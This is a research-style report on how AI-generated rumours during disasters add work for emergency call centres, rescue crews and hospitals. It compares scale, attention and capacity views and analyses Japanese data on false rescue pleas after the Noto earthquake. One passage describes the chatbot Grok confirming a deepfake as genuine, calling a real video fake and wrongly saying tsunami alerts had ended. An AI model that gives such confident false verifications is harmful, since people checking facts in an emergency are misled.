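# AI-Generated Rumours in Disasters and the Load on Emergency and Health Services

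## How a false report reaches emergency and health services

Rumours follow almost every disaster. Some prove true, but some of the false ones create work for emergency call handlers, ambulance crews and hospital staff. Generative AI now lets anyone produce a convincing picture of a burning building or a plausible plea for help within seconds. Agencies in Japan and Canada have asked the public not to trust or pass on false posts during earthquakes and wildfires. Researchers and officials disagree about whether such material adds enough work to overload a service. Much depends on what happens between someone seeing a post and a service sending a crew.

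In an invented example, a river floods a town overnight, and a social media post says that a grandmother and two children are on the upper floor of their house, the water has reached the stairs, and their phone is almost dead. The post gives a house number on a real street near the river. Hundreds of people share it, and nine of them, most of whom live elsewhere, phone the emergency services in good faith. The dispatcher sends a boat and three rescuers, who arrive forty minutes later and find the house empty because its owners left the day before. Something similar happened after Japan's Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024, when rescue teams responded to false posts and found nobody to rescue, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025).

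The post is a rumour until the crew arrives. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017), a survey of research, uses the word for any circulating information that nobody has verified at the time of posting, and rejects limiting it to false claims. The broader meaning suits emergency work because call-takers have to act before they know whether a report is true. *Information disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a report for the Council of Europe, divides false claims into misinformation, which people spread without meaning harm, and disinformation, which people spread to cause harm. A prankster who wants attention but means no harm doesn't fit neatly into either category. A more workable test is whether the person knew the claim was false. By that test, whoever invented the family spread disinformation, and the nine callers, who believed the family was real, spread misinformation.

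Generated content is text, images, video or speech that an AI model produces. It can be accurate, as when a survivor who does not speak the local language asks a chatbot to write a truthful plea for help. *CrisisFake* (2026), a collection of crisis posts for testing AI-text detectors, includes AI-written posts based on the same verified facts as human-written ones.

Crisis informatics is the study of how people and organisations produce, share and use information in emergencies. Reuter and Kaufhold (2023), in *Crisis Informatics*, credit the term to a 2007 work by Hagar and date the surge of research on social media in emergencies to about 2006. A central idea of the field is that people in a disaster improvise with whatever devices they have.

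Hurricane Harvey shows why a call centre cannot simply ignore pleas on social media. Houston's 911 system normally handles about 8,000 calls a day. On 26 and 27 August 2017 it received more than 56,000 in 15 hours, roughly eleven times the usual hourly rate, and people who could not get through posted their addresses on Twitter. Zou, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, filtered 47 million posts about the storm for English-language messages with a local postcode, read the remaining 3,062, and found 1,865 that asked for rescue. Of these, 89% gave a full address. Only 21 explained why the writer had turned to Twitter, and 11 of those writers had failed to reach 911.

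These pleas would be hard to sort by plausibility. Some people wrote on behalf of friends, so a second-hand report is no sign of a hoax. Of the 824 distinct places that the researchers could map, 41% lay in zones that the federal flood maps rate as minimal risk, so an address on supposedly dry ground is no sign of one either. (The researchers classified posts by their wording, which leaves open how many of the pleas were themselves mistaken.)

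### From the call-taker to the hospital bed

A request for help passes through several stages, each with its own shortage. At the call-taking stage, where staff find out where the caller is and what is wrong, trained people and time run short. NENA, the American association of 911 professionals, requires centres to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds. According to King County's *911 Call Statistics*, the 11 centres around Seattle answered about 95 to 98% of theirs within 15 or 20 seconds from October 2025 to September 2026. But ordinary months are a poor guide to a night like Houston's, and many centres are already short of staff when a disaster starts. In a 2025 survey, 74% of American centres had open positions, down from 82% the year before, and 22% of new trainees failed, according to EMS1 (2025), a news site for ambulance workers. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available*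 (2025) also reports burnout and a rising rate of system outages. NENA ran that survey with Carbyne, which sells emergency-call software, so its findings about centres' interest in new technology deserve more caution than its count of vacancies. When calls come in faster than staff can finish them, each false call makes the callers behind it wait longer.

The dispatcher decides which report comes first and which vehicle goes. Free vehicles and the dispatcher's attention both run short. Repetition is a weak guide to whether a report is true. Nine calls about one house feel like confirmation even when all nine callers have read the same post. Genuine pleas are repeated too. For example, the 1,667 Hurricane Harvey posts with full addresses contained only 1,031 different addresses.

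Rescue crews are short of vehicles and time. A boat sent to the wrong house is unavailable until the crew has travelled there, searched and returned. Local police and fire departments reached about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 Houston residents who had not evacuated and needed rescue, so a wasted trip there would have taken time from someone else's rescue.

Emergency departments run short of beds and of the nurses and doctors who assess new arrivals. Some patients come by ambulance, while others drive themselves without first getting advice from a call-taker or dispatcher. After a chemical leak or an attack, many of them are low-risk patients, people who seek care although the incident neither injured nor exposed them (older papers call them the "worried well"). Staff cannot know this in advance, so each one needs at least a short assessment.

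Advice lines can spare hospitals some of this work. The 53 American poison centres, which give the public and clinicians free advice on drugs, chemicals and other hazards, handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, according to their national association, America's Poison Centers (2026). Of these, 285,736 were only requests for information. The centres' capacity depends on specialist staff, who are scarce. In *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments*, a RAND study that the association paid for, Metz, Marsolais and colleagues (2026) put funding for the centres' essential functions at $175.2 million in 2024, down from $190.0 million in 2011 after adjusting for inflation. Staffing also fell. They found a large drop in information requests since the early 2010s, possibly because people now look things up online. If that is the reason, fewer worried people hear from an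 expert before they decide whether to go to hospital.

### Four routes from a rumour to extra work

In the simplest route, services respond to a false report as if it were real, as with the invented flood rescue. This has already happened with AI-generated content. In January 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1605* (2026), a youngster allegedly sent Johannesburg's emergency services an apparently AI-generated picture of a Soweto high school on fire. Staff went to the school and found no fire. Officials complained that resources were diverted, but a city's emergency service can absorb one such visit on a normal day.

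Rumours also create work when alarmed people call services or turn up in person. These people believe what they report, so there is no lie to detect. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025) records that a TikTok trend for AI-generated pictures of a strange man inside the home led to false emergency calls in the United States and Britain in October 2025. Alarm can delay crews even when nobody calls. During the 2018 floods in Kerala, in southern India, residents fled after a false WhatsApp report that a dam was about to burst. They clogged the roads and emergency operations stopped, according to an article from the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience, which adds that false reports of closed roads hindered rescuers. The number of calls and visits a rumour causes depends on the follow-through rate, the share of people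 who see the rumour and then call or go to a service because of it.

People may instead follow harmful advice and then need treatment. Iran had a large outbreak of methanol poisoning in early 2020. In *Double trouble*, Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues (2020) tentatively attribute it to false claims that drinking alcohol or disinfectant could prevent or cure COVID-19. Demand for alcohol rose, and local news reported that bootleggers bleached industrial alcohol and sold it. *An interrupted time series analysis of hospital admissions due to alcohol intoxication* found that Tehran's main poisoning hospital admitted 877 methanol patients in the year after the epidemic began, up from 78 the year before. These patients were gravely ill and many times harder to treat than people who need reassurance.

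However, the link to the rumour is weaker than it appears from the numbers. *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality* reports that, of 795 patients admitted to thirteen Iranian centres between February and June 2020, 82.1% had been drinking for recreation and 3.1% had swallowed hand sanitiser against COVID-19. The false claims may have led to dangerous alcohol entering the supply that recreational drinkers bought from, but few of the patients had followed the advice itself.

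The remaining route is the time that staff spend checking reports, even when a report turns out to be true or no crew is sent. In York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies*, the disaster researcher Ali Asgary and the computer scientist Maleknaz Nayebi argue that more complex information takes longer to confirm, and that better generative tools will make it harder to tell real from fake. They base this judgement on research and experience and do not measure the delay. The extra work is not limited to call centres. The British Columbia Wildfire Service, for example, had to issue a public warning about AI-generated wildfire pictures. Call-takers now also have to judge whether a caller's voice is real, because hoax callers have begun to use synthetic speech, as Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*.

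A rumour that a hospital has closed or is dangerous can also keep people away from care. *‘Women and babies are dying but not of Ebola’* concludes that during the West African Ebola epidemic, fear of infection and unfounded rumours that health workers were injecting patients with the virus probably led women in Sierra Leone to avoid maternity care or to come late. In *Exploring health-seeking behavior among adolescent mothers during the Ebola epidemic*, young mothers near Freetown said neighbours had urged them to give birth at home, telling them that nobody came out of the hospital alive. In Guinea, according to *Impact of Ebola and COVID-19 on maternal, neonatal, and child health care*, visits during pregnancy fell by 18% and births in health facilities by 11%, while the maternal death ratio in facilities rose by 34%. Rumour was only one of several causes, and some of the fear was reasonable,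 because people did catch Ebola in clinics. Still, a planner who looked only at attendance would have mistaken the fall for a lighter load on services.

### Why disasters favour rumours

People in danger need explanations before anyone can supply reliable ones. The psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia, whose definition appears in *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (2016), hold that rumours arise amid ambiguity or threat and help people manage risk. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024) likewise treats rumours as a by-product of people making sense of events together. On this account, the nine callers in the flooded town called because they lacked information and had reason to act quickly, not because they were stupid or malicious.

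Official information tends to come late because agencies take time to check it, while neighbours can pass on news unchecked. Asgary and Nayebi write that people normally test a warning by looking to government and established media and by asking friends, family and neighbours. A disaster can disrupt both. About half of the 57 organisations that the Japanese ministry interviewed after the Noto earthquake had network damage. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Artificial Earthquake Caused by the US"... Fake News and Conspiracy Theories*, calls to fire stations could not get through because reports from the disaster area and people trying to reach relatives had filled the lines.

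Local knowledge seems to help people avoid harm from uncertain information. In the ministry's questionnaire, about 5% of residents said such information had caused them actual damage or inconvenience, compared with 32.6% of people staying in the area temporarily. The temporary group was also more likely to have seen it, at about 90%, and perhaps had fewer neighbours to ask.

### Volume, targeting and persistence

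False reports spread during disasters before generative AI existed. When Superstorm Sandy hit the American east coast in 2012, people shared fake pictures of sharks in flooded streets and false news that the power company had cut off electricity to Manhattan. Generated content can differ from such rumours in volume, targeting and persistence.

Volume is the number of false or unverified reports that circulate in a given time. A rumour flood occurs when they arrive faster than anyone can check them. Fake videos, most of them made with OpenAI's video generator Sora, spread widely as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, and some made light of the storm, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Spread Misinformation During Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (2025). Jiji Press' *Aomori Quake Disinformation Spreads on Social Media* (2025) describes apparently AI-made videos going viral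 within two days of a Japanese earthquake that December. By July 2026, Chinese authorities were punishing people who had used AI tools to fabricate flood and disaster reports, some of which disrupted emergency work, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* (2026). The OECD's incident summaries are themselves AI-generated, so they are more useful for identifying events than for measuring them. High volume on social media also does not necessarily mean high volume at a call centre, because millions of people may watch a video of an invented flood without any of them calling.

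Targeting means fitting a report to a particular audience, place or service. A rumour that people copy from one another reaches everyone in much the same words, whereas a model can produce a version for each language or town with almost no extra effort. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that researchers have counted about 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages. A false report may also imitate an authority its audience knows. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of a police press conference that never took place, which appeared after the Bondi Beach shooting in Australia, and a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert during the standoff between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

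Persistence is how long a claim keeps circulating, including after someone has answered it. Some rumours have always lasted, and *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* puts long-standing ones in a separate category. Generated content can renew an old story with new but false evidence. When Japan began to release treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2023, twelve years after the accident, AI-generated pictures of mutated sea creatures joined the older kinds of false material. Chatbots may also prolong a rumour by appearing to confirm it when someone tries to check it. Grok, the chatbot on X, identified a deepfake image of the Bondi shooting as authentic. It also labelled a genuine police video of a London protest as fake, and that false claim drew two million views.

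## Three views of how much generated content adds to the danger

Researchers and officials largely agree that generative AI can produce false content in bulk, tailor it to a particular town and revive old rumours. They disagree about how much this content adds to the work of call centres and hospitals. On the scale view, generative AI makes false reports so easy to produce and so convincing that services can no longer check them in time. On the attention view, there was always enough material for rumours, and their effect is limited by how many people notice and believe them. On the capacity view, the cause of a surge matters little, because a service with no spare capacity fails under any sudden increase in demand. The capacity view is compatible with either of the others, but the scale and attention views conflict.

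### The scale view

Fire crews already answer false alarms, sometimes several in one night from the same shopping mall. In *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response*, Reddish (2025) considers what happens when most calls are deliberately false. Mark Reddish is a certified firefighter and emergency medical technician who was then director of external affairs at the Center for AI Policy, an American research and advocacy group. He asks whether a department that has answered nine invented house fires in a row should send a full crew to the tenth, and whether it has failed the people inside if it sends a smaller crew and the fire is real. He warns that false calls not only waste trips but also teach a service to doubt its callers, which makes it slower to help honest ones. The nine-to-one ratio is a thought experiment, and Reddish does not know of a department in this position.

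His organisation put the argument to people who would have to deal with the problem. On 30 January 2025, it held a tabletop exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia, in which participants talked through an invented crisis instead of acting it out. Public safety officials, federal agencies and national associations met at the county's emergency operations centre. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP convenes tabletop exercise on AI threats to emergency response* (2025), speakers first showed how AI was improving and forecast further advances. Participants then discussed scenarios that used tools already on the market, focusing on threats the organisers expected within six to twelve months. These included cyberattacks, false stories that erode trust in responders, and AI-generated emergency calls that call-takers could hardly tell from real ones.

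In a survey before the exercise, 87% of emergency responders were not at all concerned, or only slightly concerned, about AI disrupting their work. By the end, Reddish reports, the overwhelming majority were significantly more concerned and believed that AI could disrupt emergency response within six months. The change suggests that experienced people found the scenarios plausible once someone had walked them through the details. It is much weaker evidence of how likely the scenarios are, because the organiser campaigns for AI regulation, chose the scenarios, and asked for opinions straight after presenting its forecasts. The six months ended in July 2025. The "homeless man" prank and the picture of the burning Soweto school came later, and they led to some calls and a visit, far less disruption than the prolonged shutdowns the organisers had in mind.

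Ethan Beaty's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists bases its case on speed. Within minutes of the tsunami alerts set off around the Pacific by a powerful earthquake off Russia on 29 July 2025, people were sharing AI-generated videos of giant waves. Many clips drew millions of views before moderators and fact-checkers could respond. Meanwhile, Grok wrongly told users that the alerts had ended. Beaty cites research that the typical viral post gets half its engagement in under two hours, which is faster than most checking. In an emergency, he writes, "eventually right" is "functionally wrong". The two kinds of falsehood probably had different effects, though, because a fake wave video during a real alert supports the official advice to leave the coast, while a false all-clear encourages people to return.

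Checking a single false report can also cause considerable disruption. After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a picture that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs the line, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The bridge was sound and the picture was probably AI-generated. Network Rail had to stop the trains if it could not rule out damage, even if it doubted the picture. Asgary and Nayebi of York University expect checking to get harder, and also warn of misplaced resources and needless or late evacuations.

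Most of these cases involve one person and one post, but some researchers worry more about large groups of automated accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a "swarm" as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities, work towards a shared goal, vary what they post, adapt to the response, and need little human supervision. Platforms can spot older networks of fake accounts because they repeat the same text, whereas a swarm would look like many separate people. The paper points out that a crowd judges better than an expert only when its members judge independently. The nine callers in the invented flood had all read the same post, so their judgements were not independent.

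One objection is that such campaigns have achieved little before. During the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues answer that the operation depended on human staff, who were expensive and slow to revise their approach, and that AI removes those limits. But they write about democracy, not disasters, and say that the impact of swarms is not predetermined. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African politics, excludes ordinary botnets and human-led campaigns that use generative AI from its definition of a swarm. By that standard, the fakes seen in recent disasters, which look like the work of individuals, are not evidence about swarms.

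The scale view has official support in Britain. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports that the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security argues that the government's crisis plans cannot cope with the speed, scale and sophistication of AI-driven threats. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* reports that the institute counted at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which such threats played a significant role. Stockwell (2026), in *Riot Starter*, locates the danger in information voids, periods when people badly want news and reliable news has not arrived. This work is about terrorist attacks, riots and military confrontations, where somebody usually wants to inflame one group against another. Floods and earthquakes give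 people fewer such motives, but they also create information voids.

### The attention view

The best-known statement of the attention view is *Misinformation reloaded?*, published in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that a false claim has no effect until someone sees it, and that people can only look at so much. False claims were already easy to make, and most went unnoticed. Producing more of them would therefore change little unless many people wanted misinformation and could not find it, which they thought unlikely. Most internet users see very little misinformation, while a small and very active group seeks it out.

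They gave similar answers to claims that AI would make misinformation more convincing and more personal. Photoshop had long let people make realistic fakes, yet fact-checkers struggled more with genuine pictures taken out of context. Tailoring a message to its reader does not help much either if the hard part is reaching that reader. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also raised the possibility that distribution is the hard part, while stressing how little researchers knew. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with strong news media and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

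Simon and Altay returned to the question in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and concluded that the predicted effects of AI on the 2024 elections did not appear. They also cite an analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling false news from true and tend to err by doubting true news. This is reassuring about hoaxes, but in a disaster, people who are too doubtful may ignore a genuine warning.

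Their argument is weaker for disasters than for elections, and they partly concede this. They accept that generated content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates, though they see no reason for it to outperform authentic content even there. They also say that flooding people with content is a concern when those people are very uncertain whom to trust and cannot control what they see. People in a town with damaged phone networks an hour after an earthquake are close to that situation. Voters are hard to persuade because they hold settled opinions and loyalties, but few people have a prior opinion on whether a family is trapped at a certain address.

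A second difference matters more for emergency services. Call-takers cannot ignore a call the way the public can ignore a post. The public's limited attention protects a service from rumours that have to spread through the public first, but not from false reports sent directly to the service, as the Soweto picture was.

The attention view also draws on the work of Enrico Quarantelli and other sociologists, who have argued since the 1950s that mass panic is rare and that most people in danger act sensibly and help one another. This work counts against predictions that a fake video would send crowds to besiege hospitals. It is less reassuring about false rescue requests, because a sensible and helpful person who reads that children are trapped will phone for help.

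The magnitude 7.1 earthquake that struck Kumamoto, in south-western Japan, on 28 July 2026 provides evidence for both sides. A post on X that night, from someone who claimed to be buried alive, drew more than 300,000 views, but the address in it did not exist. A fake AI-generated news broadcast about an explosion at a shopping mall got tens of thousands of views, according to *외국인이 폭발물 설치했다"⋯日 구마모토 강진에 '가짜뉴스' 확산* (설, 2026). But the same article reports that old footage of the Noto earthquake recirculated as new, and that a post whose author claimed to have predicted the earthquake passed 3.4 million views. The story of a lion escaping from the zoo, which first spread after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, also came back, according to *熊本7.1強震假消息流竄 舊災情照獅子逃脫文再現* (TVBS, 2026). The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Claims of man-made quake spread online in Japan after Kumamoto disaster* that posts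 blaming earthquakes on human action had been circulating on X for days before the shock. People spreading rumours in Kumamoto had plenty of material without AI, and a short plea for help can be written without a language model.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives a broader count, covering more than 150,000 posts on X to which volunteers had attached notes about misleading pictures or video. Genuine material with a false description made up 60% of the image posts and 76% of the video posts, compared with 16% and 13% for AI-generated material. This favours the attention view, but the AI-generated share was growing, and AI images were about one and a half times as common among the most viral 1% of posts as in the whole collection. They got more of their engagement from likes, and less from replies and reposts, than the misdescribed material did.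 The collection leaves out anything that no volunteer noticed, which could include the most convincing fakes.

In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed whether 112 items could lead to real consequences. The fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated all of them, and all may have involved AI. The researchers judged that 66 had little or no potential for harm. Too few people believed 24 of these, 19 concerned trivial topics, 17 were only narrowly inaccurate, and believers of the remaining six lacked either the means or the motive to act. They judged that the other 46 could plausibly contribute to harm. About 63% of the 112 items concerned politics, and Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in only 33. The same test applies well to disasters, but the result is more worrying, because anyone who believes a rescue request and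 has a phone has both the means and the motive to act.

Critics of the attention view can also question its reliance on established media. Simon and Altay expect most people to rely on a few trusted outlets, which have strong reasons to avoid fakes. Yet several major British outlets, including The Times, published pictures of an Afghan earthquake that were probably AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *'Afghanistan earthquake' images used by major UK media outlets*. They removed the pictures after Full Fact contacted them. The mistake shows that a newspaper can make a fake more credible, at least for a while, though it did not send anyone to a false address.

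Some evidence suggests that both sides have focused on the wrong effect. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied how people in India and Taiwan used or resisted AI-made political material. Deception was not the main purpose, and Indian creators often made the use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risk. AI offered efficiency, especially in working across languages and evading detection. If the same holds in disasters, generated content will mostly increase the number of versions of a claim, and only sometimes the number of people who believe it.

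### The capacity view

People who run call centres tend to think first about how long callers wait. Fairfax County's 911 centre handles more than a million calls a year, and about 60% of them are not emergencies. In WTOP's *Fairfax Co. pilots AI for nonemergency 911 calls* (2025), an official named Clarke explains that the same staff answer both kinds, so a 911 caller may have to wait while they deal with something minor. The capacity view extends this reasoning from ordinary days to disasters. It holds that if routine calls can already delay urgent ones, any sudden addition will too, whether it comes from a storm, a broken phone system or a rumour.

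This argument depends heavily on timing. Suppose a rumour leads 500 people in Fairfax to call 911. Spread over a day, their calls would add less than a fifth to the usual total of about 2,700. If they all called within an hour, they would raise that hour's load from an average of about 115 calls to more than 600. Callers would wait just as long whether the rumour started with an AI model or with a person sharing an old photograph.

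Hurricane Harvey is the strongest evidence for this position. Thousands of people in real trouble were enough on their own to overwhelm Houston's 911 system. Delays also have ordinary causes. In Fairfax, callers with limited English used to wait up to ten minutes for an interpreter, according to Fairfax County's *FCPD Assistive 911* (2026). A report by the US telecommunications agency, NTIA's *9-1-1作战中的人工智能驱动转型*, adds rising call volumes and ageing equipment to the shortage of staff. Futurism's *Train Stopping* quotes a Network Rail spokesperson complaining after the Lancaster hoax that such pictures add "to the high workload of our frontline teams", which implies that the teams were already busy.

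In 2025 Fairfax, which hosted the exercise on AI threats, began testing an AI assistant for non-emergency calls that need no crew, to make room in its queue. NTIA credits such tools with cutting non-emergency calls by up to 40% at one American centre and by about 36% on average at another. At a centre with Fairfax's mix of calls, a 40% cut in non-emergency calls would remove nearly a quarter of all calls. That could outweigh the extra calls from many rumours, but the reduction may be smaller during a flood, when a much larger share of callers need a crew.

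Emergency planners' priorities fit the capacity view reasonably well. *The Rise of False Information* (2026), from the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, reports that practitioners' greatest difficulty in a crisis is gathering, validating and sharing accurate information. Yet they rank misinformation only 21st among the risks of the next five to ten years. The institute concludes that many of them underestimate the threat. Another possible explanation is that they see false reports as one more part of a checking job that was already too big for their staff.

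The capacity view goes too far when it treats all demand as alike. More staff and vehicles are the right response to a genuine surge, and neighbouring services send help after a visible disaster. False reports occupy the same crews without helping anyone, and they make true reports harder to trust. They can also create demand where there is no disaster, as in Lancaster, which gives planners no reason to bring in extra staff beforehand. A service that only adds call-takers will answer false calls faster but still send boats to houses where no one needs rescuing.

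### Where the predictions differ

Few of the people quoted above have made forecasts about emergency services that are specific enough to test, but their arguments imply different answers to seven factual questions.

| Question | Scale view | Attention view | Capacity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there more false reports than before? | Many more, in more languages and with more local detail | More generated ones, largely in place of old photographs and copied text | The yearly total matters less than how many arrive in the same few hours |
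| Who sees them, and for how long? | Large audiences, before anyone can check; old claims return with new "evidence" | A few posts get nearly all the views, and most fade unseen | Views matter only within the area that a service covers |
| How many people then call or go to hospital? | More than before, because the reports are specific and convincing | Very few, because most people ignore a claim or check it first | Even a small share is too many if the service is nearly full |
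| Will synthetic voices bring many false calls? | Yes, and call-takers will struggle to recognise them | Few, because hoax calls were always easy and few people make them | Each call takes up staff time, whoever or whatever is speaking |
| How much extra demand overloads a service? | Less than AI can cheaply produce | More than rumours normally cause | Often very little, and ordinary surges get there first |
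| Can detectors filter out generated reports? | Not reliably, because generation improves faster | Even a perfect detector would miss the real footage with false captions | Only if checking an alert takes less time than handling the report |
| Do corrections work in time? | Usually too late for the first wave | Often, because people turn to sources they trust | They help if they reduce calls during the busiest hours |

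The scale and attention views are easiest to tell apart by how many emergency calls a widely viewed rumour leads to. The false plea in Kumamoto drew more than 300,000 views, which is compatible with both. Dozens of calls about that address in the local fire service's log would support the scale view, while one call or none would favour the attention view. Testing the capacity view would also require a record of how long other callers waited that night.

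## Are there more false reports than before?

The best evidence comes from Japan, where the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a government research institute, counted false rescue requests on X after two large earthquakes. It found one among 573 requests after the Kumamoto earthquake of April 2016, when X was still called Twitter, and 104 among 1,091 after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of 1 January 2024. AI is an obvious possible explanation for the increase, because text and image generators became widely available between the two earthquakes. But X also changed in those years, and many of the suspicious posts after Noto were copies of one another, which anyone can make without AI.

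### How NICT counted false pleas

NICT used D-SUMM, a system it had built to summarise social media posts about disasters. D-SUMM analysed a tenth of the Japanese-language posts on X, picked out reports of damage or danger, and grouped them by municipality. In the first 24 hours after the Noto earthquake it found 16,739 such reports, of which 1,091 asked for rescue, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024). The system also flagged reports that other posts contradicted, including 254 of the rescue requests.

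NICT's researchers then estimated which requests were false by looking, for example, for addresses that do not exist and text that matched hoaxes already in the news. They also compared the requests with information about the actual damage, according to the Nippon.com article *False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake*. Kentaro Torisawa of NICT presented the analysis to a government study group that April (Torisawa 2024, *NICTにおける取り組み、検討のご紹介*).

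Chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Since D-SUMM read only a tenth of posts, 104 false requests imply roughly 1,000 on the whole of X that day. The single false request of 2016 could stand for anything from one to about 55. Even at the top of that range, false requests rose almost twentyfold. (The true margin is somewhat wider, because people copy one another's posts and a sample can catch a cluster of copies or miss it.)

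The other rescue requests also increased, from 572 to 987, although D-SUMM found fewer disaster reports in total than in 2016. People in Japan had probably become more used to asking for help on X, or to passing on other people's requests. This could explain some of the extra false requests, but not the rise in the share of requests that were false, from 0.2% to 9.5%.

NICT judged which rescue requests were false after the event, and warned that its estimates could be wrong. One of its checks relied on hoaxes that the press had already exposed. Journalists were looking for false rescue requests in 2024, whereas the best-known rumour of 2016 was about an escaped lion, so NICT may have missed some false requests from 2016.

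The checks also miss false requests that nobody contradicts and that contain no obvious error. Original, plausible pleas are the most likely to pass as genuine, and language models make them easier to write, so the count is least reliable for the kind of false request that AI would affect most.

Finally, two earthquakes are a very small sample. The Noto earthquake struck on a public holiday and knocked out mobile phone masts for long periods, and either could have affected who posted pleas for help and from where.

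X gave the ministry a much higher figure of about 21,000 posts related to "rescue requests" among the main posts containing false information about the earthquake. NICT's sample implies only about 11,000 rescue requests, true or false, in the first day. Many of X's 21,000 may have come later, or X may have included posts that quoted a false plea or warned against it. Without a definition, the figure cannot be used as a count of false pleas.

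NICT judged no more than 104 of the 254 contradicted requests to be false, so at least 150 may have been genuine. A control room that rejected every contradicted request would have rejected more possibly genuine requests than false ones.

### What the false pleas led to

According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the wasted rescue trips at Noto happened because false posts led people to ask local governments and other authorities for help. The ministry did not publish the number of trips.

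In the first of these cases to lead to an arrest, a man in Saitama Prefecture, near Tokyo, posted on X at around 7 p.m. on the day of the earthquake that his family was trapped under a collapsed house in the city of Wajima. He is believed to have made about a dozen such posts that day. Someone living outside the disaster area saw them and alerted the Wajima city government. Police officers went to the address and found no collapsed house and nobody hurt, according to The Japan Times. A police cyber unit identified the account, and Ishikawa police arrested the man, a 25-year-old company employee, in July 2024. He admitted the allegations and said he had wanted a lot of responses.

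Nothing in the reported case involves AI. The man needed an address and a few sentences, and he relied on a concerned stranger to contact the authorities. If NICT's estimate is right, his dozen posts made up about 1% of the false pleas on X in the first 24 hours, so a fairly small number of persistent people could have posted a large share of them.

Arrests are no guide to how common false pleas are, because police pursue only a few of them. Police also arrested a man over the lion rumour in 2016, but one prominent arrest after each earthquake is poor evidence that false pleas are no more common than before.

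### Copied posts and payment for views

In *Reports on the situation of circulation of dis-/mis-information*, Shibuya and Nakazato (2024) of the University of Tokyo collected 2.3 million Japanese-language posts containing the word "earthquake" from roughly the first 56 hours after the earthquake. Among posts that also contained a term linked to false claims, such as "#SOS" or "artificial earthquake", they searched for very similar texts posted by at least ten different accounts. They found 3,938 copies of 54 texts, including 1,742 copies of a single text.

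From the language of account profiles, the researchers estimated that people who do not use Japanese wrote 91.9% of the copied posts but only about 17% of all the earthquake posts. Shibuya's later slides, published by Miyagi Prefecture, put their share of the copies at about 85%. Either way, a large majority of the copies probably came from people with no connection to the disaster area.

Many of the copies did not ask for help, including some that expressed sympathy and others that attached an old tsunami video unrelated to Noto. Damage and rescue were still two of the five main topics. Some of the copied pleas gave invented addresses, and others gave real ones.

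A copied plea can do harm even if the original was true. After a family has got out, strangers may keep posting their address as if they still needed help, and a crew that responds makes a wasted trip. Such a post does not clearly fit either of NICT's two categories, true and false.

In 2023, the year before the Noto earthquake, X began to pay users according to how many views their posts received, which gave people a reason to copy posts. In slides, Shibuya describes Noto as the first large disaster in Japan after the change. A representative of NICT told Nippon.com that more and more posts used copied or false content to gain views. Shibuya and Nakazato sorted 71 false or misleading posts from news reports by apparent motive, and had to add a category for money earned from views because existing classifications lacked one.

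The motives are partly guesswork, because the researchers inferred them from the posts. They allowed that some people had copied pleas out of kindness, hoping a rescuer would see them. The study is preliminary and omits every post that X or its author deleted before 23 January 2024. If the worst posts disappeared first, the true number of copies was higher.

Comparing X with other platforms also suggests that payment is a more likely cause than AI. People on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had the same AI tools, but Shibuya and Nakazato did not find similar mass copying on Facebook or Instagram, and they saw hardly any Japanese-language posts on TikTok from people who did not otherwise use Japanese. This evidence is only suggestive, because their Facebook and Instagram data covered mainly large accounts and left out most ordinary users.

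This evidence shows that much of the suspicious material at Noto was produced by copying, and that people had a financial reason to do it. It does not rule out a role for AI, because a search for near-identical texts cannot find false pleas that are all worded differently.

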